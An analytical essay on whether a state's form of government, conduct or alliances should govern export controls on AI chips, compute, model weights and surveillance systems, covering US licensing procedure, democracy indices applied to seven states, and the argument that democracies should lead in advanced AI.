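# Whether a state's values should limit who controls advanced AI and what it exports

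## What is being controlled, and how export controls work

An export control is a law that requires a company to get a government licence before it sends listed goods, software or technology to certain places, users or uses. Governments wrote these laws for weapons and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or repressive uses. The same laws now cover a good deal of artificial intelligence, where two licence requests can look much alike on paper but raise different concerns. When a supplier asks to ship a few thousand advanced processors to a data centre abroad, officials worry about what a rival power might build with them, which nobody can tell from the chips. When a security firm asks to sell cameras with face-recognition software to a foreign police force, officials worry about the people the cameras will film.

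In both cases somebody will ask how the rulers of the buyer's state come to power, how it treats its own people, and who its allies are. Governments and scholars disagree about whether the answers should matter. Some hold that a democracy can safely have things that an autocracy should not. Others reply that states are legal equals, that only specific abuses justify a refusal, or that the democracies doing the judging have a stake in the outcome.

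The dispute involves three questions that people often conflate: who may hold the most capable AI, what a company may sell and to whom, and whose proposals should become technical standards. The first concerns strategically important AI, meaning the chips, computing capacity and leading models that could shift the balance of power between states or between a state and its people, whether a country builds or buys them. The second concerns individual sales to particular customers, which export licences regulate. The third concerns agreed specifications that let products work together, which officials often copy into procurement rules and national law. No goods cross a border when a committee adopts a standard, so export licensing does not apply. Someone could refuse to sell cameras to a police force that tracks a minority and still accept a video format that engineers from the same country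 proposed.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree which goods to keep from the Eastern Bloc, and one member could veto another's sale. After the Soviet collapse, the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996. It does not target a bloc, and Russia and several former Warsaw Pact states joined it. Its 42 participating states keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods, which have included some internet surveillance tools since 2013, and exchange information on arms deliveries to non-members. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each state decides its own licences. Changing the lists requires every member's consent, and Russia blocked new entries that other members proposed in 2022 and 2023. The Netherlands then controlled advanced chipmaking equipment under its own law, the United States did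 the same for AI chips, and other members adopted largely matching national rules.

### What a government can withhold

Before Wassenaar's members list an item, they consider whether buyers can get it from non-member countries, whether governments can effectively control its export, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. The layers of AI differ widely on these points.

Chipmaking equipment is the easiest to withhold. The machines are enormous, few firms can build them, and only one, the Dutch company ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A buyer cannot copy a machine by taking it apart, and needs the maker's engineers and spare parts to keep it running. Withholding equipment takes time to have an effect, because factories still have their old machines. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's law firm summary, *New Export Controls on Advanced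 Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, describes US rules that together targeted China's access to advanced chips, its supercomputers, and its ability to make such chips itself.

Chips are expensive and easy to transport. A government can count them as they leave the factory, but a reseller can pass them on to someone the licensing office never approved. Export lawyers call this diversion. A country that cannot get the best chips can also connect larger numbers of weaker ones, though this takes more electricity and engineering.

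A company can also use chips without owning them, by renting compute, the processing capacity for training and running models, from a data centre in another country. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports, advised that such a service fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and treats the agency's rule of November 2026 as a significant exception to it. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round limits on physical shipments. The rule's legal basis is open to argument. BIS had urged Congress to pass a remote-access law, and WilmerHale observes that it apparently did so because it thought it needed the new power. Rented compute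 is in one respect easier to control than chips, because a data centre can cut off a tenant later, whereas chips are gone once they have shipped. But the operator has to know who the tenant really is.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as a computer file, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. The file is easy to copy, so a government can withhold weights only while the developer keeps them secret, and the developer's security matters more than customs checks. The United States included a control on certain weights in a January 2025 rule, announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and removed the control in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *Part 732*, the chapter of the export regulations that explains companies'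 duties, places publicly available software and technology outside the rules, with a few exceptions such as some encryption software. By the same principle, weights that a developer posts for anyone to download would also fall outside licensing.

Most users of a leading model never have access to its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back. The developer can refuse a whole country or close an account overnight without involving customs. It has more trouble finding out who the answers are for, because a customer in a permitted country can pass them on. A customer who is shut out may also switch to a rival's model or one with published weights. The November rule affects this kind of access indirectly. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), it covers data-centre customers that train or provide models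 for companies from restricted countries.

Finished surveillance systems come last in the chain and consist of cameras, storage, servers, and software that identifies or tracks people. They usually come with a contract, a named customer and an installation crew, so a government can identify a specific sale to refuse. But the customer may be able to buy from another seller. BIS (2024) records exporters' warning that the items in human-rights cases are often ubiquitous and have many uses.

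### How a licence decision runs

The American procedure matters most for AI hardware because US law also applies to American technology abroad. BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, and over some goods that foreign plants make with US technology. *Part 732* reduces any transaction to five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project. The exporter works through these facts before BIS sees anything.

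The exporter first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control, such as national security or crime control. BIS will classify an item on request, but the exporter is responsible for classifying it correctly, and an honest mistake does not remove the duty to have a licence. Items that fall under the regulations but have no entry on the list are classed as EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a licence.

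The exporter next checks the destination on a table called the Country Chart, which lists countries down one side and reasons for control along the top. If there is an X where the item's reason for control meets the buyer's country, the exporter needs a licence unless one of the published exceptions applies. The exporter skips the chart for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, which have their own, stricter provisions. Akin Gump's *Significant New U.S. Person and Other Export Controls Proposed* explains that a list-based control like this applies to the listed countries regardless of the customer or its plans.

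An exporter who finds no X still has to check the end user. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, which it often refuses. By July 2024 it had listed 103 organisations for human-rights reasons. For advanced chips, the check extends to the buyer's parent companies. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that even before the November 2026 rule, the United States required licences for shipments to about 40 countries, and for shipments anywhere to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A shipment to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt would therefore need a licence.

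The remaining check is end use, and an exporter has to look beyond the first delivery. Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from those same countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also cover chips that are already installed. If a data centre later starts serving such customers, its operator must request authorisation at that point, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier cannot protect itself by not asking about customers. Katten's lawyers advise that if the data centre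 refuses to provide customer information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

When a company applies for a license, BIS's *Part 750* gives the agency nine days to approve the application, return it, refer it to other departments or signal a refusal. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review any application, and they have thirty days to recommend approval or denial. A department that doesn't respond counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency operating committee, then to an advisory committee, then to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The time limits for all these stages add up to ninety days, which excludes some delays, such as checks on the buyer and requests for assurances from its government. If BIS intends to refuse an application, the applicant gets written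 reasons and twenty days to respond.

How officials approach a licence application depends on the review policy for the item and the destination. Under a presumption of denial the applicant starts at a disadvantage, while under case-by-case review the outcome is open. The choice between these policies can matter more than the control list. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review without taking the chips off the list. For crime-control items, such as fingerprint equipment, BIS generally considers applications favourably unless there is civil disorder at the destination or a risk that the buyer will use the goods to abuse human rights. In October 2020 it extended that policy to items it controls for other reasons, so human-rights risk can now count against a chip application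 too, at least on paper.

Enforcement begins with the licence, which covers only the items, uses and parties named in the application. A false statement in the application voids the licence from the day of issue. BIS can also attach conditions. For chip sales to China, the conditions printed in the Federal Register cap a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and require the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. BIS also checks buyers, sometimes before it issues the licence, and if the buyer's government obstructs the check, BIS considers that in its decision. After delivery, enforcement depends on someone noticing where the goods have gone. In November 2026 Democrats in the House of Representatives were seeking records on a chip-diversion investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia, to find out whether American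 officials had mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Why a camera system has a purpose and a chip does not

In July 2024 BIS proposed adding face-recognition systems "specially designed" for mass surveillance and crowd scanning to the crime-control entries on its list. The proposal left out systems that merely let a person into their own phone, car, home or workplace. Those systems compare a face with the template of the person who claims to be there, while surveillance systems search for an unknown face in a database of many people. This difference can be seen in the software and the database, so a regulator can write it into a list. Some cases are unclear, such as the machines that scan faces at airports, which were raised straight away in a National Law Review article. Eleven of the 22 people and organisations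 that had answered a BIS consultation in 2020 wanted controls on users and uses instead of lists, partly because fast-moving technology makes a list obsolete, but an engineer and a lawyer could both apply the distinction in the 2024 proposal.

The phrase "specially designed" is hard to apply to an H100, because the same chip can train a chatbot, model proteins or match faces for police cameras. BIS's own description of a face-recognition system lists "processing computers" among its major components, alongside cameras, storage and software. General-purpose language models raise the same problem, since one that summarises medical notes can summarise intercepted messages just as readily. Neither product has a feature that identifies the use a regulator would want to forbid. Officials can specify a chip's speed, but a speed limit restricts hospitals as well as security services.

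The November 2026 rule sorts chips by purpose in one case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. But these systems run on ordinary chips that the operator could set to other work the next day, so the exemption depends on the operator keeping accurate records and telling the truth. For everyone else, the rule relies instead on facts about the customer: where it has its headquarters, who owns it, and whether the United States has an arms embargo on that country.

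## Judging a state by its form of government, its conduct or its alliances

An official can identify the state behind a customer from its headquarters address. Governments then judge that state by its form of government, its conduct or its alliances, and people often confuse the three. A minister may call a country authoritarian when she is actually worried that chips are being diverted from its warehouses to China, or when she is thinking of one police database.

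Under the regime-type test, an official judges a state by how its rulers come to power and who can restrain them. She needs an index that scores those things, a cut-off score, and a date, because scores change. A state can fail the test without ever having misused computing technology. The result is evidence about future misuse because it indicates whether a court, a parliament, a newspaper or the voters could stop the government if it later wanted to use a system against its critics.

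Under the conduct test, a policymaker judges a state, or one of its agencies, by what it does. She needs a list of acts that count, such as mass surveillance of a minority, along with a standard of proof, a time period, and a way for an offender to clear its name. The test gives her evidence of present wrongdoing, but that evidence helps predict future conduct only if offenders tend to continue. That is a fair assumption about a ministry that has just built a tracking system, but a weaker one after a change of government.

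The alignment test judges a state by its alliances, or by the risk that it will pass technology to a rival. It provides evidence only about leakage, since a state can imprison its dissidents and still guard a shipment of chips carefully. The result also depends on who is judging, so Washington and Beijing could use identical criteria and produce opposite lists. Alliances don't always predict leakage, because a treaty ally with careless customs officers may leak more than a neutral state with strict ones.

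### How the indices measure regime type

The most detailed scores come from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project with an institute at the University of Gothenburg. Typically five or more experts rate a country on each indicator, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. The project combines the ratings into indices from 0 to 1, with a margin of uncertainty. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elections, suffrage, and freedom of expression and association. The Liberal Component Index covers the courts, the legislature, civil liberties and the rule of law. The Liberal Democracy Index combines the two.

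Regimes of the World uses those numbers to sort countries into four classes, as Our World in Data explains. In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose the chief executive or the legislature in multi-party elections. In an electoral autocracy they can, but they lack the freedoms, such as expression and association, that would make the elections meaningful. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. To count as a democracy, a country must score above 0.5 on the electoral index and hold free and fair elections. To count as a liberal democracy, it must also score above 0.8 on the liberal component and meet minimum scores for access to justice and predictable law enforcement.

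A country has to meet each requirement separately, so it can score higher overall than another country and still be placed in a lower class. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) give Brazil 0.70 on the liberal index and Italy 0.64, yet class Italy as a liberal democracy and Brazil as an electoral one. They count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. But 21 of these countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side, and the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the breakpoints arbitrary and warn that countries in different classes may be quite similar.

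Freedom House, an American organisation, gives each country up to 40 points for political rights and up to 60 for civil liberties, and uses the two scores to classify it as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Countries with the same total can have different statuses. In Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*, Bhutan and Albania both have 69 points, but Bhutan is Free, with 33 points for political rights, and Albania is Partly Free, with 28.

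Polity, an older series, scores states from −10 to +10, and researchers usually count +6 and above as democracy. The Center for Systemic Peace, which produces it, describes the series' subject as "political practices rather than promises or proclamations". The public yearly scores for all countries end in 2018, so they are little help in classifying states today, although the centre has updated its account of the United States to early 2025.

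Whether the United States counts as a democracy depends on the index and the year. The Center for Systemic Peace lowered the country's Polity score to +8 in 2016, which still counts as democracy. Victor, in *The US is No Longer a Democracy. Will It Stay That Way?*, quotes the centre's 2025 judgement that the country is no longer a democracy and lies "at the cusp of autocracy". The centre also lists a successful coup on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Neither V-Dem nor Freedom House goes that far. V-Dem lowered the country's score on its liberal index from 0.75 to 0.57 in a single year, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores in its records since 1789 show a larger drop. V-Dem no longer classes the country as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than fifty years, but still classes it as an electoral democracy. Freedom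 House took three points off the country's score, leaving it at 81, its lowest since the 0–100 scale began in 2002, but still rates it Free.

So an official who wants to know whether the United States was a democracy in 2025 can get an answer of yes, yes with reservations, or no. The answer may also be out of date, because V-Dem's experts score elections only in election years, and the American election scores for 2025 still describe the 2024 vote. In November 2026 Freedom House launched a quarterly assessment of American democracy, which should show changes sooner than a yearly report.

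A deeper problem with using these scores to test regime type is that they already include some of the conduct that a separate conduct test should detect. Civil liberties make up 60 of Freedom House's 100 points, and V-Dem's liberal index includes censorship and respect for personal freedoms. A finding that low-scoring states repress more is therefore partly circular. One way to try to separate the two is to look at political rights alone. Freedom House gives India 31 out of 40 points for political rights, the United States 32 and Brazil 30. India's lower total comes almost entirely from civil liberties. V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy partly because it counts freedom of expression and association as conditions of a meaningful election, whereas Freedom House counts them as civil liberties.

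### Seven states under the three tests

The table below applies all three tests to seven states. Its rough measure of conduct is the part of Freedom House's internet-freedom index that covers violations of users' rights, such as surveillance, prosecution for online speech and physical attacks. The scores come from the 2025 edition, which covers June 2024 to May 2025. A country with no violations would get 40. The index covers more than AI, and harm by private actors also lowers the score, so a low score is a reason to look closer but does not by itself prove that a government is at fault. The alignment column reflects Washington's point of view because the United States controls the chips that most buyers want.

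| State | Nord and colleagues: class and liberal score, end of 2025 | Freedom House: status and total, 2026 | Freedom House: online user rights, out of 40 | Alignment, seen from Washington | Where the verdicts part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Closed autocracy, 0.04 | Not Free, 9 | 0 | The rival itself | They agree: it fails every test |
| UAE | Closed autocracy, 0.08 | Not Free, 18 | 5 | Defence partner with close commercial ties to China | Fails on regime and conduct; alignment is arguable |
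| Singapore | Electoral autocracy, 0.36 | Partly Free, 48 | 17 | Close security partner; a trading hub where chips can change hands | Weak on regime, stronger on alignment |
| India | Electoral autocracy, 0.26 | Partly Free, 62 | 17 | Security partner that also buys Russian arms | The two indices disagree about its elections |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy, 0.32 | Partly Free, 65 | 25 | NATO ally that has courted Chinese investment | Weak on regime, passes as an ally |
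| Brazil | Electoral democracy, 0.70 | Free, 73 | 19 | Partner, and a founder of the BRICS group with China and Russia | Passes on regime; doubtful on conduct and alignment |
| United States | Electoral democracy, 0.57 | Free, 81 | 25 | The judge | Passes on regime; level with Hungary on conduct |

Only China gets the same result on every measure. An official would refuse five of the seven states if she refused all those that V-Dem classes as autocracies, but two if she refused only those that Freedom House rates Not Free. The rankings also differ, with Singapore above India and Hungary on V-Dem's liberal index but below both in Freedom House's ranking, and Brazil and the United States swapping places.

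The conduct column depends on a pass mark that someone has to choose. A mark of 10 would exclude China and the UAE. A mark of 20 would also exclude Brazil, a democracy, but still admit Hungary, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy. Alignment sorts states differently again. A coalition of democracies would include Brazil and leave out Singapore, while a coalition to keep chips from China might well prefer Singapore. Governments also drop the regime-type test when something else matters more to them. Nord and colleagues class Ukraine as an electoral autocracy, with 0.24 on the liberal index, but the governments that most strongly promote democratic solidarity have been arming it since 2022.

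The V-Dem scores describe the end of 2025, so they miss whatever changed afterwards, including any effect of Hungary's election in April 2026.

### Hard cases

A conduct test is hard to apply to an autocracy that does not use AI against its people. None of the autocracies in the table is a clean example, though some poorer ones might qualify only because they lack the equipment. A government may refrain by choice or because it lacks cameras, chips and engineers, and its record looks the same either way. If only the lack of equipment was holding it back, the conduct test would approve a sale that leads it to use AI against its people. Regime type adds information here, but judging by it treats a ruler who chooses restraint the same as one who only lacks hardware. An official could instead approve the sale with conditions, but that helps mainly with things the supplier can later cut off, such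 as rented compute.

The opposite case is a democracy that does use AI in ways that would count as repression elsewhere. V-Dem classes Israel as an electoral democracy, and Freedom House rates it Free, with 73 points. According to press investigations, its army used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants and so as possible targets. The army says that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. Israel's score is of little use in settling this dispute, because Freedom House scores Gaza and the West Bank separately, at 2 and 22. It also scores Indian Kashmir separately from India, at 38. A regime score mostly reflects how a government answers to its own citizens, so it can be high while the government exercises great power over people who cannot vote in its elections.

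A repressive agency inside a democracy raises a different problem, because a national score averages over institutions. A country with excellent courts may have a border force or an intelligence service that the courts barely oversee. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) found that AI systems under executive authorities, particularly in security and military institutions, often escape formal oversight. Those institutions are also likely customers for surveillance AI, so the national score may be most misleading where it matters. Judging the agency instead, by refusing the border force and selling to the hospital, works only if the hospital's computers stay in the hospital. If they are moved, there is some chance of finding out in a country with independent auditors and an inquisitive press, but much less in a closed autocracy. An official who judges agencies therefore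 still has to consider the regime.

A democracy that buys a technology may collapse while the technology is still in use. If the chance of a breakdown in any one year is *p*, and the item stays useful for *n* years, the chance of a breakdown within its useful life is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As an illustration, if *p* is 2 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent for a chip that lasts five years and about 33 per cent for a chipmaking machine that lasts twenty. It can therefore be reasonable to sell a government chips but too risky to sell it the machines that make them.

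Past scores were not much of a guide to which states would decline. Pew Research Center's *Democracy indicators show a decline in America’s standing in recent years* gives the United States' 2005 Freedom House score as 93. Freedom House reports that Hungary has lost 28 points in twenty years and now has 65, so it also started at about 93. An official choosing a safe place for a machine that would last twenty years would have had no reason, on that scale, to prefer one country to the other. Nord and colleagues count 31 liberal democracies in 2025, down from 45 in 2009, and list 44 countries that are now becoming more autocratic, including Italy and the United Kingdom.

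She could look at the trend as well as the level. Nord and colleagues keep a watchlist of countries that are at least three-quarters of the way to the threshold the researchers use for a decline. In 2026 it includes Portugal, which has 96 points from Freedom House. Most people would find it absurd to treat Portugal as a doubtful destination for chips, but a rule that reacts early enough to catch the next Hungary will raise many such alarms. Roughly 70 per cent of the declines in the current wave reversed, but a recovered democracy cannot take back what the previous government copied or sent abroad.

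### "Authoritarian practices" and the reply

Some scholars use "authoritarian" to describe government practices, such as tracking opponents or weakening oversight, and hold that these occur under any kind of regime. Sania and colleagues distinguish this sense from the strict sense, which classifies regimes, and examine six AI systems: Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States, police vans with live face recognition in Britain, SlimmeCheck in the Netherlands, Lavender in Israel, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in China, and Sfera in Russia. They trace each system through ten stages, from the original idea through procurement and testing to oversight and its present state.

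The researchers found the same factors enabling abuse in democracies and autocracies, in varying combinations, though they had expected these factors to differ a good deal between regimes. Authorities pooled administrative data and used it for law enforcement or political punishment. Regulations had gaps and failed to deter misuse. Users did not follow the procedures meant to keep a human in charge, and some systems encoded traits that identify members of vulnerable groups.

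*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that internet freedom declined for the sixteenth consecutive year and that "governments across the ideological spectrum" imposed new barriers. In the previous edition, half of the 18 countries that Freedom House rated Free online had lost points.

Six cases can prove that authoritarian practices occur in democracies, but not how common or severe they are, because Sania and colleagues chose systems that already fitted a category of surveillance, predictive policing or information control and compared them regardless of scale, purpose or impact. A Dutch municipal system counts as one case, as does a platform that police use across Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs. The internet scores show how large the gap remains. The United States lost three points in the 2025 edition but still had 73, against China's 9.

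A defender of the regime-type test can accept all of these findings and reply that abuse happens everywhere, but regime type predicts how far anyone checks it. Two of the six systems illustrate this. Amsterdam piloted SlimmeCheck on welfare applications, found that it was biased, and dropped it. Outsiders learned how the Chinese platform worked largely because Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app and somebody leaked official documents, and no Chinese court is known to have restrained the platform.

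The reply is convincing for countries at the extremes but less so for those in the middle. V-Dem's liberal component measures the restraints that the reply relies on, and the 2025 scores that Nord and colleagues report are 0.91 for Brazil, 0.77 for Singapore, 0.75 for the United States, 0.67 for Hungary, 0.58 for India, 0.26 for the UAE and 0.14 for China. China and the UAE are far below the others, as a defender would expect. But Singapore, an electoral autocracy, scores about the same as the United States, given a margin of about 0.06 on each. If the worry is unchecked abuse, a country's regime class is a poor summary, and an official would do better to use the liberal component directly. She should still give elections some weight of their own, because Singapore's restraints operate under a party that has governed since 1959, and nobody has seen how they would hold up if it were about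 to lose power.

The strongest argument for considering a state's form of government is that misconduct is easier to document in open societies. Sania and colleagues could study only systems with enough public documentation in English, and they acknowledge that gaps remain for systems that governments keep secret. Audits, procurement notices and investigative reporting accumulate where officials have to publish and journalists can work. There will therefore be more evidence about an open society's conduct, and evidence about a closed one may be scarce for reasons that should count against it. An official who compares the two without allowing for this rewards secrecy. She can use regime type, or at least press freedom, to judge how much a clean record is worth.

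### What counts as a state's values, and whose conduct counts

Governments that speak of "shared values" may mean what a state professes, what its law says or what it does. Almost every state would pass a test based on what it professes. China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, and Hungary belongs to the European Union, whose founding treaty lists democracy and the rule of law among the Union's values.

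Law is better evidence, since an outsider can read it and a citizen can sometimes enforce it, but practice can differ widely from it. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) credits the United States with "robust formal protections" for expression and belief but also records new infringements on fundamental rights. Sania and colleagues call accountability procedures that nobody meaningfully enforces "symbolic safeguards". A rule that an officer must confirm every face-recognition match is a symbolic safeguard if officers simply approve them all.

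A state's conduct is what matters to the people it watches, and it is what the indices are mostly meant to measure. But conduct is hard to establish, and an official needs a policy for states where she can't establish it. Treating a lack of evidence as innocence rewards secrecy, while treating it as guilt amounts to judging the state by its form of government. A third option is to ask the buyer's government to admit inspectors before and after the sale, and to count a refusal as part of its conduct. An autocracy could then pass without becoming a democracy, though inspectors see only what the buyer lets them see.

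It also matters whether the judgment is about a state, an agency or a company. The form of government is a feature of the whole state, because no ministry has its own courts and elections. Conduct is usually that of a particular agency, and exported technology often leaks through a company, which may have owners in one country and a warehouse in another. Many bad arguments apply a verdict on one of these to another, as when someone refuses a hospital computers because of what the police did, or clears a firm because its government is an ally.

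Even the right unit to judge can be hard to identify. Sania and colleagues conclude that developers, administrators and users share responsibility for abusive systems, and that fragmented systems evade oversight because they are decentralised. Flock Safety, for example, is a private company that supplies licence-plate readers to many separate local police forces, and no single office decides what the whole network does. An official compiling a list of repressive agencies might be unable to identify anyone in such a network to include.

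## The argument that democracies should lead in advanced AI

Many people who want officials to turn autocracies away also think democracies should build the most capable AI systems first and stay ahead, above all of China. They support controls on chips as a means to that end. The argument developed among American AI companies and the policy circles around them. An official can vet customers one at a time without having a view on which country should have the best AI.

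### From the "entente" to pacing the frontier

The United States began broadly restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo recounts how Washington at first worried that anybody might misuse advanced AI, then came to worry that China might reach human-level AI first and gain "unspecified advantages" from it. Two essays published in 2024 specify such advantages.

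In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed an "entente strategy". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he credited the idea to a draft from the research organisation RAND. A group of allied countries would expand their AI quickly while keeping key chips from rivals. Autocracies would then have to choose between becoming liberal democracies and sharing AI's economic benefits, or facing a military superior to their own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes his hope that democracies could turn their superiority into "a durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991".

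Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the other, "Situational Awareness". He thought that once AI could do AI research, a lead of only months might be decisive, and he wanted a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations to secure that lead. When the United States was plainly going to win, it would offer China non-interference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in return for safety rules and a ban on spreading the technology. Unlike Amodei, he would let autocracies share the benefits without giving up autocracy, as long as they gave up the race. In his version, a state's form of government decides who should win but not who may benefit afterwards.

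In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at lower cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made chip controls "even more existentially important". Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate that December for Amodei's company, Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. He added that Anthropic had stopped serving companies majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, wherever they are based.

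Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this argument. It describes two hypothetical futures. In the first, Washington tightens controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, stops Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, and China has nothing comparable to that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI firms find few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, and the United States has leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes in its restrictions open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster in its economy and army, its hackers get further into foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres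 spread through poorer countries.

These two scenarios differ in both policy and result. Anthropic describes no future in which Washington tightens controls and China catches up anyway, and none in which Washington relaxes them and China still lags. The scenarios illustrate what the company fears, but they can't show that controls cause the different results.

In the autumn, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that companies must slow down so that safety work could keep pace. He proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democracies, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, set out principles for legislation but still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states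 to build AI first". Amodei wants the United States to seek agreement with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Slowing down makes it harder to stay ahead unless the rival slows too, so the case for pacing has become a case for tighter controls, as Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) observes.

### The six premises

Put together from these statements, the argument runs as follows:

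1. Advanced AI gives whoever holds it great power over rivals and over citizens.
2. Rulers have needed large numbers of people to carry out repression, and AI will remove that need.
3. The political system in which developers build the most advanced AI shapes the rules for its use.
4. Accountable governments are less likely to abuse it.
5. Denying rivals chips and models preserves a lead.
6. A lead makes it easier to develop AI safely and to bargain with rivals.

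Therefore democracies should lead, and should withhold chips and models from the autocracies that might overtake them.

Premises 1, 2, 5 and 6 are empirical predictions about what machines, companies and governments will do. Premises 3 and 4 are partly moral, because they depend on judgments about which rules are good and which uses count as abuse. The conclusion needs a further moral claim that advocates seldom spell out, namely that preventing this abuse justifies the harm to everyone the controls keep waiting, including Chinese patients and students who have no say in how their government behaves.

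Premises 1 to 4 are reasons to want a democracy to lead, while premise 5 is about how to keep it in the lead. If premise 5 is false, democracies might still deserve to lead, but export controls would be the wrong tool. If premise 4 is false, the argument becomes an ordinary one from national interest, which China could make just as well.

### Power over rivals and power over citizens

Premise 1 has a strong and a weak version. Amadori and colleagues call the strong one the "dominance doctrine". It holds that the first country with sufficiently advanced AI will use it to improve AI further, that its lead will grow until nobody can catch up, and that it will then use the result to design weapons and defences that neutralise its opponents at little cost. Anthropic describes the weak version, a contest with no finish line in which it matters who has the best models, who uses them most widely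 at home, whose technology the rest of the world runs on, and who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval.

Some good evidence supports the milder version. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. According to the company, the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China's government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

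Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need enough strength to deter aggression, but he finds the larger claim "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginally better model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances are left out of the argument. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report similar doubts among strategists. Some fear that AI could locate an enemy's submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence, but the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, and others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly.

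Nobody has settled how much a lead in AI matters, because that depends on what happens if AI can build its successors without human help. Rhodium Group's analysts say the fundamental question is whether reaching that point would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. An official who expects a decisive lead has reason to make very large sacrifices to keep a rival from reaching that point first. If she expects gradual effects, she faces a serious but familiar kind of military competition, in which being a few months ahead or behind matters much less.

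Premise 2 concerns a state's power over its own people. A ruler who wants to watch everyone needs informers, censors and police, who cost money and sometimes refuse orders. Anthropic argues that this dependence has always limited authoritarian rule and that powerful AI may end it. It cites Xinjiang, where state agencies combined face recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. A sceptic can answer that software doesn't arrest anyone, but Amodei worries that AI could take over the use of force too. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay hostile to his conclusions, lists among his fears swarms of armed drones that choose their own targets.

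A better objection is that premise 2 supports a democratic lead much less than it seems to. Military power is relative, so being a year ahead of a rival helps even if the rival keeps improving. But a government's power over its own citizens depends on what its systems can do, not on how they compare with other countries' systems. The Xinjiang systems did not require a leading model. And in Anthropic's hopeful scenario, China still gets the 2028 models by 2029 or 2030, and its police can then use them. So a democratic lead would postpone automated repression in China by a year or two, but not prevent it.

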